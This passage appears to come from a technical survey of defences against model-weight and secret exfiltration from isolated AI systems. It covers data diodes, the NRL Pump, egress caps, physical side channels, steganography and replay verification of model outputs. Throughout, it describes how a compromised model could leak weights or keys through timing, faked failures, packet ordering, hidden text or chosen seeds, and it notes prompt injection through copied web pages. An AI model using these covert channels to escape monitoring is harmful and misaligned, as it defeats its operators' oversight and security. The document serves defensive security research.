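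The cheap diode lacks an independent evaluation. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products, has seven levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Under GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, an EAL2 diode is enough to feed a Restricted network, but a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret network needs a "high assurance" one. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* advertises a diode certified at EAL7+, and the company offers speeds of up to 10 gigabits per second, at which a terabyte takes less than 14 minutes. The certified diode relies on the same physics as the cheap one, and its buyer pays for evidence that the device is what it appears to be.

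### Which way the diode points

A diode that points inward protects confidentiality and enforces the Bell-LaPadula rules in hardware. Governments have used such links since the 1990s. Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes one that engineer Curt Nilsen designed for arms-control monitoring, to give people on classified systems access to unclassified data. The guarantee is important for an isolated AI system because it holds even if the system is completely compromised. A model trying to leak its own weights cannot send anything back through the diode, however capable it is.

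A diode guarantees one-way flow only on its own link. Story and den Besten's test computers also had an ordinary Ethernet cable directly connecting them, which let the sender control the receiver during experiments, and both were on the campus network. That was reasonable for measuring packet loss, but in a secure facility either connection would have made the diode pointless. An operator has to show that no other cable, radio or carried disk provides a way out. The diode also needs a locked room, since anyone who can reach it can plug in the missing fibre.

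A diode that points outward protects the integrity of the sending side, as in Biba's model. Gleeson and Donovan describe one at OPAL, an Australian research reactor. Scientists who run experiments with the reactor's neutron beams need data from its control system, but nobody on their network should be able to send that system a command, so the diode lets data out and nothing in. Stevens suggests a similar arrangement for a bank that wants to publish figures from a tightly controlled system.

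An outward diode does not protect the confidentiality of data on the sending side. Stevens recommends this orientation only between networks at the same classification level, because hostile software on the sending side could send any secret through. An outward diode on an isolated AI system would stop an attacker from steering a compromised model over that link, but the model could still follow instructions it already had. At the speed of the $70 build, the model could send out a terabyte of weights in an afternoon.

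### Keeping a local copy of the internet

An inward diode suits an isolated AI system best when users mainly need to read. The operator copies a large part of the internet through the diode, and the model searches that copy instead of the live internet.

Stevens outlined the method for web pages. A program on the outside downloads the pages on a list, sends them through the diode, then checks them for changes and sends any new versions. The same program can fetch research papers, software packages and the weights of new models. On the isolated side, another program verifies each file's checksum, stores the file and adds it to a search index. When a user asks a question, the model searches that index and reads the results, so no query goes outside as it would in a live search.

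Pydiode is fast enough to transfer large collections, and would send a million papers of two megabytes each in about ten and a half hours. After the first full copy, the collector needs to send only additions and changes, which is how Stevens proposed to keep a copy of a database up to date. Large databases need extra work because their usual copying software requires two-way communication between the servers.

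If the collector chooses what to fetch based only on what is outside, its choices reveal nothing about the isolated side. But if a researcher inside finds a page missing and asks a colleague outside to add it to the list, that request is an outbound message. If a compromised model suggested the page, its choice among a million possible pages could carry almost 20 bits, so 13 such requests could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The operator can avoid most of these requests by collecting whole categories, such as every new paper in a field, whether or not anyone inside has shown an interest.

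A local copy also has limits that more bandwidth cannot remove. It is only as current as its last update, and the model cannot use it to log in to a website, fill in a form or query a service that generates pages on request. The model's answers stay inside the isolated system, so a user who wants to work with them elsewhere needs another way to transfer them out.

### Hostile content and opposed diodes

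A diode passes whatever the sender puts into it. Stevens warned that imported programs, and documents with harmful macros, could overload the receiving system or destroy or alter its data. Screening can catch some of these files, but it offers no guarantee like the one that comes from having no return fibre. A language model can be attacked with just a prompt injection on an ordinary web page. The attacker gets no secrets back through the diode, but the diode doesn't stop a user from later carrying data out by hand.

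Some organisations install a second diode that points outward. The GCSB manual explains that separate paths for incoming and outgoing data make it much harder for an attacker to use the same path both to launch an attack and to get the results out. It also advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses a diode, since a sudden change may indicate an attack.

Two diodes facing opposite directions still form a two-way link. If both connect directly to the same pair of computers, software can send requests along one fibre and replies along the other, giving an attacker an ordinary network connection. Safety then depends on the components in the outbound path, such as a guard that inspects every message before it reaches the outward diode. The diodes ensure that outbound data cannot bypass the guard and that nobody outside can reach the guard through its output cable, but the guard can still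 let through a message it should block.

### The broadcast terminal

Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) make broader claims for one-way links in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*. They propose an AI terminal for hospitals, banks and defence sites that has no network interface and receives all its data by satellite or television broadcast. Their prototype runs a small language model, with about two billion parameters, on the device. The user's phone sends the terminal a decryption key by optical signal and reads the results from an optical signal that the terminal displays. They disclose a provisional patent application on parts of the design, so they may have a commercial interest in the paper's claims.

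One of their theorems applies the diode guarantee to a receive-only satellite terminal, which has no transmitter for that channel, so no software can make it transmit there. The argument is sound. A broadcast can also serve many sites at once. They estimate that delivering a one-gigabyte model would take about two and a half minutes. At the same rate, a terabyte would take almost 42 hours.

The other theorems depend heavily on definitions. Srinivasan and Vasu define a remote attacker as one who acts through conventional networks, and the institution's network as the set of devices with network interfaces. The terminal has no such interface, so it is outside the network, and a worm that spreads only between devices on the network cannot reach it. This rules out a large and important class of attacks, but not malicious software that arrives in the broadcast.

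For that case, the design requires the terminal to check each item's digital signature before using it. A signature shows who approved the data but doesn't show that the data are harmless, so a signed web page can still contain a prompt injection. The proof also includes the claim, without support, that an attacker cannot produce valid items without physically compromising the signing infrastructure. If the computer that holds the signing key is on a network, a remote attacker might take it over and send a malicious update to every terminal. The paper acknowledges that a stolen signing key would allow this, but treats it as a supply-chain threat outside the main result.

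The return path is a more serious problem. Srinivasan and Vasu say that session output does not travel over any network, yet the terminal delivers it to a networked phone. A remote attacker who had already taken over the phone could read the output and capture the decryption key. They recognise the risk to the key but class it as a physical attack because the phone has to be near the terminal, even though the attacker can be elsewhere.

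The phone also reports the start and end of each session to a central server. A compromised terminal could leak data by varying when it displays the code that ends the session. If the server could distinguish 60 different moments, each session would leak almost six bits this way. The displayed results could carry far more.

The paper extends its conclusions to terminals that use an ordinary internet connection with outbound traffic disabled by software. These terminals have a network interface, so the theorem about devices without one does not apply to them. The claims hold best for the version with a receive-only antenna, and only for attacks that need an inbound network connection or a reply over the broadcast channel, but even there they do not show that secrets cannot leak out.

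### The acknowledgement as the smallest return path

A sender on a one-way link gets no confirmation that its data arrived. If the receiving computer crashes, the sender may keep sending for hours and delete its own copies of files that never arrived. Stevens's solution was to have software on the isolated side list the missing serial numbers and have a person carry the list out by hand, since an electronic reply might be a covert channel.

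Carrying the list of missing items by hand does not remove the return channel if the software that writes the list is compromised. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose five missing items out of 1,000, so a false list of five can carry almost 43 bits. Six such lists could carry an encryption key, and the courier would see only serial numbers.

The smallest automatic reply is an acknowledgement, a fixed signal that means "message received". It can still carry information through variations in its timing. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) worked out how much information the timing could carry and proposed a device to reduce that amount. The device became known as the NRL Pump, after the US Naval Research Laboratory, where they worked.

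Their analysis starts with an ordinary relay that stores messages in a buffer until the isolated side takes them. The relay acknowledges each message once the buffer has room for it. A compromised program on the isolated side stops taking messages until the buffer is full. The relay can then accept a new message only when the program removes an old one, so the program controls when each acknowledgement is sent. It can signal a 0 with a delay of *T* and a 1 with a delay of 2*T*.

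To find the capacity, let *N*(*k*) be the number of different signals that fit into a time *k*. Every signal ends with either a short delay or a long one, so

*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − *T*) + *N*(*k* − 2*T*).

This is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, and it gives a capacity of log₂ 1.618 ÷ *T*, or about 0.69 bits in each period *T*. With more possible delays, the capacity approaches one bit per period. No acknowledgement can arrive faster than the system's fixed overhead, *O*, so the channel carries at most 1/*O* bits per unit of time. With an overhead of one millisecond, the limit is 1,000 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

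### How the Pump limits the leak

The Pump also stores messages in a buffer, but it separates its exchange with the sender more thoroughly from its exchange with the isolated side. When a message arrives from outside, the Pump stores it, waits a random time and then acknowledges it. It delivers the message to the isolated side separately and keeps its copy until that side confirms receipt. Message numbers prevent the Pump from storing the same message twice after a crash.

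The Pump keeps a moving average of the isolated side's last *m* response times and sets the random delay so that the outside sender waits about that long on average. If the isolated side has been taking 10 milliseconds per message, acknowledgements also take about 10 milliseconds on average. An honest sender loses almost no throughput, because sending faster would only fill the buffer.

Kang and Moskowitz chose an exponential distribution for the delays, so short delays are common, long ones are rare and there is no fixed maximum. A maximum would help an attacker. If random delays never exceeded 20 milliseconds, for example, a compromised program could send a clear signal by holding a message longer than that. A real Pump must cap the delays, but the cap can be far above the average delay.

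The moving average makes signalling slow. To control the acknowledgements, the compromised program must let the buffer fill, which requires it to respond slowly. Slow responses raise the average, and a higher average lengthens the delays that follow. To send another clear signal, the program must first respond quickly many times to bring the average down again. From this, Kang and Moskowitz derived a worst-case capacity of

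1/(*n* × *O*),

where *n* is the number of messages the buffer can hold. A buffer of 100 messages therefore cuts the limit from 1,000 bits per second to 10 in the earlier example. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 25,000 years to leak. A 30-kilobyte document would take less than seven hours, and the encryption key about 26 seconds.

Kang and Moskowitz did not fully prove the bound. They examined three ways to exploit the Pump. For one, in which the program signals by shifting the average without filling the buffer, they gave an informal argument and said a full analysis would be complicated. They also considered combinations of the three methods and saw no order-of-magnitude improvement, but did not prove that none exists.

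### Short secrets still fit

A year later, in *Covert Channels*, the same researchers explained why even a correct capacity figure can mislead (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994). They describe a channel that sends its first bit in one tick of a clock, its second in two ticks, its third in four and its fourth in eight. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is *n*/(2ⁿ − 1). This rate approaches zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 ticks. Because capacity measures only the long-run rate, a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret.

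The "small message criterion" was proposed as an addition to any capacity limit. It specifies how long a message the designer will tolerate, how quickly it may leak and how accurately it may arrive. A designer might rule out a leak of 256 bits within a year to protect an encryption key, or a leak of even one bit to protect a yes/no fact.

Moskowitz and Kang argued that the Pump performs well by this standard, since its delays make it very difficult to send even a small message quickly, and a designer can lengthen them for more sensitive data. The argument is reasonable for messages that must leave within seconds, but weaker against a patient attacker with one fact to send. A compromised program could stop accepting messages at an agreed hour. The buffer would fill, acknowledgements would stop, and an accomplice outside would read the silence as "yes". A real crash could cause a false signal,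 but repeating the silence on several days would let the accomplice tell the two apart.

Adjusting the random delays cannot remove this channel while the buffer is finite. Senders use acknowledgements to check whether the receiver is working, and a receiver that can report a failure can also fake one. Moskowitz and Kang themselves concluded that designers can never completely eliminate covert channels from practical high-assurance systems, largely because such systems need this kind of reliability.

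The Pump also requires more trust than a diode. Its buffers, averages and random delays all depend on software or electronics working correctly, and Stevens expected it to be significantly harder to evaluate. In *The Pump*, a review of the project's first decade, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005) list manufacturing and certification among the project's difficulties. The extra trust may be worthwhile for a database in which one lost update corrupts everything that follows. The operator of a library of papers and web pages can send everything twice and do without acknowledgements, because a missing item can wait until the next night.

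## Limiting how many bits can leave

The Pump slows a leak without stopping it. A designer who accepts some leakage can cap the rate in advance, which changes the guarantee from "nothing outside depends on the secrets" to "at most this many bits per second leave". Like the earlier limit of 16 possible replies, this cap holds whatever the model sends, but unlike that limit, it allows full answers.

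Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed protecting model weights by capping uploads, which security engineers call egress limiting. Weights are very large files, so they take longer to steal than emails or source code. An operator might therefore be able to set a cap so tight that an attacker who controlled every server couldn't get the weights out, while customers still received answers. Even a looser cap would force the attacker to use a substantial share of the link. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything. This guarantee depends on the device that enforces the cap and on there being no other way out.

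### A hardware cap around the weights

The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a requirement for SL5, RAND's highest security level. It keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that itself has no outside connection. Control SC-7(10), which builds on a general NIST control against data theft, requires hardware to limit how fast data leave each enclave. The hardware enforces the limit even if other defences fail and nobody notices the attempted theft. Anything too large for the rate-limited link must travel on encrypted physical media.

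The control assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. According to the draft, operators need other controls if it isn't. The draft doesn't set a rate limit. Operators choose one based on the size of their model and the attackers they expect, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long.

The time to leak a secret is its size divided by the rate. The table applies this to the four secrets from the earlier comparison, assuming the attacker can use the whole link.

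| Secret | At 1 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 TB | 250,000 years | 250 years | 93 days |
| A document, 30 KB | 2.8 days | 4 minutes | a quarter of a second |
| An encryption key, 256 bits | about 4 minutes | a quarter of a second | under a millisecond |
| One yes/no fact | 1 second | a millisecond | a microsecond |

The figure of 250 years is too optimistic, because a thief can compress the weights first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model about 16-fold, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to run, but a thief can use extra time and computing power to repair the model afterwards. Measurements on a larger model suggest that 100-fold compression may be possible, although Brown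 and colleagues did not test whether that model still worked. At 1 kbit/s, a terabyte of weights takes 16 years to leak after 16-fold compression and two and a half years after 100-fold compression.

Those times also determine the chance of catching the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily probability of detection, for example 0.1%. At that rate, a theft lasting 16 years has about a 0.3% chance of finishing unnoticed, but one lasting two and a half years has a 40% chance. An operator should therefore base the cap on the size of the smallest useful version of the model, not the file on disk.

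### How low the cap can go

A rate of 1 kbit/s is ample for a team that reads what the model writes. It carries 125 characters a second, or about 1.8 million words a day, and delivers a one-page answer in 24 seconds.

Software agents need far more. In the companion post *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg (2026) estimated that about 20 AI safety researchers and their agents generate 5 gigabytes of outbound data a week, an average of about 65 kbit/s. At that cap, a terabyte of weights would take almost four years to leak, or about three months if the thief compressed it 16-fold. The same cap would barely protect an adapter, a small file that specialises a public model and may be the only secret part of it. Adapters are often 10 to 200 megabytes, so by Rinberg's estimate one could leak in 20 minutes to eight hours.

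The SL5 assumption does not hold for a large public service. Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about a terabyte. A cap high enough to let the text through would therefore delay the theft of the weights by only about a day. One reader of the post objected that an attacker who used the entire link would leave every customer without an answer, and someone would notice. Rinberg agreed, and described the cap as a way to give defenders more time to detect and respond to an attack.

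An operator can lower the cap by sending less or by compressing what is sent. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat text to about 9% of its original size, using a specially adapted language model as the compressor. They reached 3% or 4% on competition mathematics problems by asking the model to restate its answer briefly before compression.

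The thief's compression can cancel this gain. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day could lower its daily limit to 90 gigabytes by compressing the text to 9% of its size. But if the thief compresses a terabyte of weights to 63 gigabytes, sending them under that limit takes only about 17 hours. Rinberg and colleagues argue that weights are generally harder to compress than text. That is true if the thief wants an exact copy, but a thief who accepts a slightly damaged model can compress the weights further.

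The same researchers also tried to reduce an answer to ten bits. A small model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes/no questions about it, a large model inside replies, and the small model revises its draft. A copy of the small model inside can work out the questions, so they don't have to cross the boundary and only the ten replies leave. At ten bits per answer, a compromised model would need 26 answers to leak an encryption key and 800 billion to leak a terabyte.

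Rinberg and colleagues tested the method with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, Haiku used ten bits from Opus to correct 23% to 72% of its answers on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. The 72% came from a set of only 12 problems, and Haiku corrected 67% of them when it answered its own questions instead of asking Opus. On a set of programming tasks, Opus's help raised the rate only from 36% to 38%. Opus also had the correct solutions when it replied, which it would not have in real use. In these tests, ten bits usually carried little of the large model's knowledge, and Rinberg says the method is not ready for production.

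### What AI companies say about their own limits

Anthropic has described outbound limits in two reports. In May 2025, it called its controls "preliminary" and said it expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal model weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had already required its staff to learn how data left its systems, which made unusual traffic easier to spot. The company also described the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case these became necessary.

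In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims only that the limits make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither report gives a rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic also says in the 2026 report that its defences do not yet cover nation-state attackers with new methods, or insiders with access to the systems that process weights. A hard physical cap would be most useful against these attackers.

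*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining a limit on how many bits can leave with a rule that every message leaving the server must match an incoming request. A compromised server then could not start a transfer itself and would need an outside accomplice to keep sending requests.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists egress controls among the company's basic defences. In August 2026, OpenAI described a blunter response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and staff reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. OpenAI said this caused great cost and delay.

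### Timing and order on the permitted cable

A device that counts only the bits inside messages misses any timing channel, so a link that passes 1 kbit/s of text may leak more than that.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to remove these extra channels. The device is designed for a future international agreement on AI, under which an inspector would check that a data centre's owner was not running forbidden work. The design therefore treats the owner as the suspected sender and routes every cable between the AI computers and the outside through the device. An isolated laboratory could use the same arrangement against its own compromised servers.

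The device treats each packet in several ways:

- **Header rewriting.** Every packet carries technical fields besides its content, and the sender can choose some of them freely. The device overwrites these with random numbers and fills unused space with zeros. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right program.
- **Re-timing.** The device stores packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so small variations in the sender's timing disappear.
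- **Fixed ordering.** Each connection sends a fixed number of packets in each time window, and the device sends the connections in an order that it sets itself.

If either side supplied the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them. The owner and the inspector therefore each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Each side can observe the other's equipment through an optical splitter, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The device also computes a fingerprint of the content, so an inspector can later check what the owner claims to have sent.

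Fixing the order of packets is essential. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 100-gigabit link whose device releases packets every 10 milliseconds. Up to 625,000 small packets fit into each window, so the number sent can carry about 19 bits, or roughly 1.9 kbit/s. At that rate a key leaks in about a seventh of a second. The order of packets from different connections can carry much more. Ten packets from ten connections can go out in 3,628,800 different orders, which is almost 22 bits, more than the packet count carries in a whole window. Once the device fixes both the count and the order, the sender can signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to leak far less but do not give a figure.

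A compromised system can also leak data by faking hardware failures. Published failure rates suggest that a cluster of 200,000 AI processors has about 96 genuine failures a day, and an attacker could fake that many without looking suspicious. If each fake failure cuts off an answer at one of 8,000 possible points, it carries about 13 bits, for a total of about 1 kbit a day. This is about the same rate as the earlier timing channel of 1,000 one-bit replies a day, enough to leak the key within hours, but leaking the weights would take millions of years. An inspector can look for unusual failure rates, or the device can add its own false failures so that outsiders can't tell which ones carry a signal.

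The estimate counts only the point at which an answer stops, but a sender could also choose which answer to interrupt. Picking one answer out of a million carries almost 20 more bits. If the receiver can see all the traffic, this could more than double the daily total, though it would still pose no threat to the weights.

The Secure Gateway Device has not yet been tested in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at 39 megabits per second, but existing equipment already rewrites headers at 100 gigabits per second, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months of a small team's work. The device does not alter the text of the answers, which they estimate could carry orders of magnitude more hidden data than any other remaining channel.

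### Leaks that bypass the cable

Computers also give off radio waves, sound and heat, and they share power lines and cooling water with their surroundings. Any of these could carry a signal past the cap. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information that such a channel can carry:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR).

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, and *B* is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range available to the sender. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the received signal's power divided by the noise power. With 10,000 hertz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is 10 kbit/s. A signal 100 times stronger than the noise raises the limit only to about 67 kbit/s.

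A defender can lower each quantity. Filtering blocks some frequencies, which reduces *B*. Shielding weakens the signal and jamming adds noise, so both reduce the SNR. Because of the logarithm, reducing the SNR has less effect while the signal is strong, and a tenfold reduction in signal power may cut the capacity by only a third. Once the signal is well below the noise, the same reduction cuts the capacity almost tenfold, so shielding and jamming work best together.

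*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys what such channels can achieve. MIRI studies how countries could verify agreements on AI, and in this paper too the suspected cheater is the data centre's owner. The table gives experimental rates from the survey and how long one terabyte would take at each.

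| Medium | Measured rate | Conditions | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, from unmodified hardware | 300 kbit/s | very close range | 10 months |
| Radio, from unmodified hardware | 100 kbit/s | through 15 cm of concrete | 2.5 years |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kbit/s | 0.7 m | 4 months |
| Ultrasound in air | 180 kbit/s | 6 m | 17 months |
| Sound in solid metal | 17 Mbit/s | through 6 cm of steel | 5 days |
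| Sound in steel and water | 4 Mbit/s | through layers, not along a pipe | 23 days |
| Power lines, from unmodified hardware | 1 kbit/s | software alone | 250 years |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bit/s | 1.5 m, through a metal cage | 6,300 years |

The survey gives only estimates for some media. The estimates are megabits per second for hidden optical fibre or modems attached to power lines, and hundreds of kilobits per second for electrical signals in cooling water.

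The fastest results required purpose-built transmitters, which someone would have to hide in the building. A compromised model can use only the hardware already there, and it would also need a receiver nearby. The rows for unmodified hardware therefore matter most to a laboratory that controls its own purchases. Even the slowest channel in the table could transmit an encryption key in six seconds and the document in under two hours.

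### Shielding, jamming and inspection

MIRI accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second because that rate is of little use for secretly training a model and allowing it makes the defences much cheaper. To hold a channel with a gigahertz of bandwidth to 1 kbit/s, the defender must make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, a ratio of −62 decibels. Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, over a wide range of frequencies. An enclosure around AI computers would be hard to shield this well because it needs openings for air, power and fibre.

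The example design in the survey puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight server racks and a jammer inside it. The defender also installs a receiver and, knowing what noise the jammer produces, can subtract it and listen for signals it would otherwise hide. An attacker who cannot predict the noise cannot subtract it. Ordinary radios have cancelled their own noise this way by a factor of about 8,000. Gaps and soft mounts between racks stop vibration, and cooling water falls through open air inside a tank, which breaks the path for sound.

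Power cables are harder to protect. They must carry current at about 60 hertz, and commercial filters also let through frequencies in the kilohertz range. MIRI calculates that even with such filters, the 64 power cables of an eight-rack group could together carry between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s. According to the survey, jamming should reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. The 64 cables could still carry a total of 1 kbit/s or more, so an operator who wants to limit the total to 1 kbit/s has to add up the channels instead of testing each one separately.

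Inspectors look for whatever the metal and the noise don't stop. If a fraction *p* of the racks contains a hidden device and inspectors examine *n* racks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that each inspection finds any device that is present. With devices in a tenth of the racks, that chance is 65% for ten inspections and about 95% for 29. Taking a rack apart completely is the most reliable way to find a device but may destroy the rack. At about $4 million a rack, ten such inspections could cost $40 million.

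MIRI estimates that the materials cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and its range is wide mainly because nobody has yet mass-produced suitable power filters.

The survey is based on three weeks of research, and some of its capacities are order-of-magnitude estimates. Nobody has built or attacked a prototype. The author invites readers to find channels missing from the list and is unsure whether even destructive inspection would favour the defender.

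Its optimism also depends on the adversary. MIRI assumes a "covert adversary", one who has agreed to monitoring and loses everything if caught cheating once. Even a small risk of discovery may deter such an adversary from using a channel. A foreign intelligence service that wants one encryption key needs to succeed only once and may not care if someone finds out afterwards. The Shannon–Hartley capacity limits apply to both adversaries, but the deterrence argument applies only to the first.

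### Which secrets a cap protects

A cap protects a secret if the attacker cannot get enough of it out while it still matters. At 1 kbit/s, about 39 gigabytes can leave in ten years. A terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold, to 63 gigabytes, is too large to leak in full in that time. If 100-fold compression works, the weights shrink to 10 gigabytes and the cap must be at most 250 bit/s. In both cases, an operator can choose a rate that protects the weights and is still high enough to carry a small team's answers.

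No useful limit protects the document. Keeping 30 kilobytes inside for ten years would require a limit of about 66 bits, or eight characters, a day. Half a document may also be worth stealing, whereas Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The encryption key would need a limit of one bit every two weeks, and the yes/no fact a limit of zero.

Frequent key changes do not solve the problem, because at 1 kbit/s each new key could leak within a second. A better defence is to keep the key where the compromised system cannot read it. Thiergart and colleagues require AI processors in the enclave to hold keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot access. This defence does not work for documents, because a model has to read them to answer questions about them.

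## Information hidden in a model's ordinary answers

An outbound cap limits how much text leaves the isolated side, and the Secure Gateway Device removes most channels other than the text itself, but neither changes the words. Steganography, hiding a message in ordinary-looking data, works in text because most questions have many acceptable answers. A sender and a receiver who have agreed on a rule can convey information by which answer the sender chooses. If a model could answer a question equally well in 1,024 ways, its choice can carry 10 bits while a reviewer sees only a good answer.

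The number of acceptable answers grows exponentially with length. A paragraph with 20 places where either of two words would do has 2²⁰ versions, or 20 bits of choice, even if its content stays the same. Free text is therefore harder to release safely than a grade or a test result.

### The prisoners and the warden

The standard example of hidden communication comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden, who reads every message. If the warden finds anything in code, both go into solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent. For an isolated AI system, the prisoners are a compromised server and an outside accomplice, and the warden is whoever checks the outbound answers.

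Simmons's prisoners attach an authentication code to each message, a string of bits that proves who wrote it. The prisoners can use some of those bits to carry a hidden message instead, without affecting the visible one, as Simmons later summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If they use 16 bits of a 64-bit code this way, a forger's chance of success rises from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 1 in 2⁴⁸, which is still tiny. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the code.

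An active warden both reads and rewrites messages. In one twentieth-century case, a postal censor apparently destroyed a code by changing "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?"

The Secure Gateway Device acts as an active warden for the technical fields of network packets. Text is harder to rewrite, because changing one character can break a program or falsify a measurement. A warden that must preserve the text's meaning also preserves any information carried by the choice of content. If a language model does the rewriting, it becomes part of the trusted computing base, and a prompt injection in the text could take control of it.

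### Why no filter can catch every hidden message

Information theory limits how much information a sender can hide in an answer. If honest answers to a prompt have an entropy of *H* bits, a sender whose answers follow the same distribution cannot reliably hide more than about *H* bits in a single answer.

Cryptographers proved in 2002 that a sender can come close to this limit with almost no added risk of detection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* restates the theorem, which assumes that ordinary cryptography is possible. For any detector that runs in a reasonable time and wrongly flags a fraction α of honest texts, there is a scheme for hiding messages whose texts the detector flags at a rate of at most α plus a negligible amount. The sender in this version may need an impractical amount of computing, but existing schemes for language models already hide almost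 as many bits as the entropy of the response.

Filters can still catch crude attempts to hide information. One kind looks for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers, and another uses a language model to measure how surprising the text is. An attacker who knows about these filters can write text that passes both.

### Replaying the model

The owner of an AI system has an advantage over Simmons's warden, because the owner knows the procedure that produces every honest message. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. A starting value, called a seed, determines the whole sequence of random numbers. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore give the same answer every time, which removes the choice between possible answers that steganography needs.

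Replay verification uses this to check a server that may be compromised:

1. A trusted gateway records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks recorded answers at random and runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer together.
3. That single pass gives the probabilities at every position. The verification server regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the sampler should have picked each time.
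4. It compares those tokens with the ones in the answer and scores the differences. Staff investigate if the differences are too large.

The verification server reads the finished answer instead of writing its own, because a single different token would change everything after it. Reading is also typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing.

Two honest runs can still differ slightly, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how many other requests they are handling. The errors are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In 1,000 runs of OpenAI's 4o-mini with the same prompt and seed, the outputs formed a tree in which about 95% of the points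 had a single continuation, and most of the others had two.

An attacker can hide information in these near-ties, where a deliberate change looks like a rounding error. The verification server therefore estimates how likely it is that noise produced each token. It labels plausible tokens "safe". An implausible token is "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top and "dangerous" otherwise. A free choice from a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, while a choice among the top eight carries three.

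### The security game and its theorems

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes the theft as a game. The sender receives a random *n*-bit secret and the seed, then writes an answer. If the verifier flags the answer, the sender loses. Otherwise, the receiver reads it and wins by recovering all *n* bits. A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ.

Suppose the verifier would accept *N* different answers to this prompt with this seed. As with the earlier limit of 16 possible replies, seeing one of them multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most *N*. The conspirators' advantage over a blind guess is therefore at most

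(*N* − 1)/2ⁿ.

The main theorem limits how much information an answer can hide, even if both conspirators know the seed. If the verifier leaves *b* bits of choice per token, an answer of *ℓ* tokens has at most 2^(*bℓ*) acceptable versions, so a secret of *n* bits needs about *n*/*b* tokens. The theorem also bounds the false alarm rate, but that bound exceeds 100% for any *b* below 17, so the real rate has to be measured.

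Two other theorems cover a receiver who does not know the seed. In the experiments, noise left a real choice at only about 2% of tokens, and the theorems can treat each as a choice between two options. One theorem limits the leak to slightly more than 0.02 bits per token if the server has too little time to search through many possible answers. The other has stricter conditions and should give a tighter limit, but its formula as printed gives about 0.86 bits for the same values, which suggests an error.

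The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The log is complete and nobody can alter it.
- The verification server is honest and cannot itself leak the secrets.
- The attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the seed. A server that could try *k* seeds and send whichever answer it preferred could hide up to log₂ *k* bits in text that replays perfectly.

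### What replay leaves open

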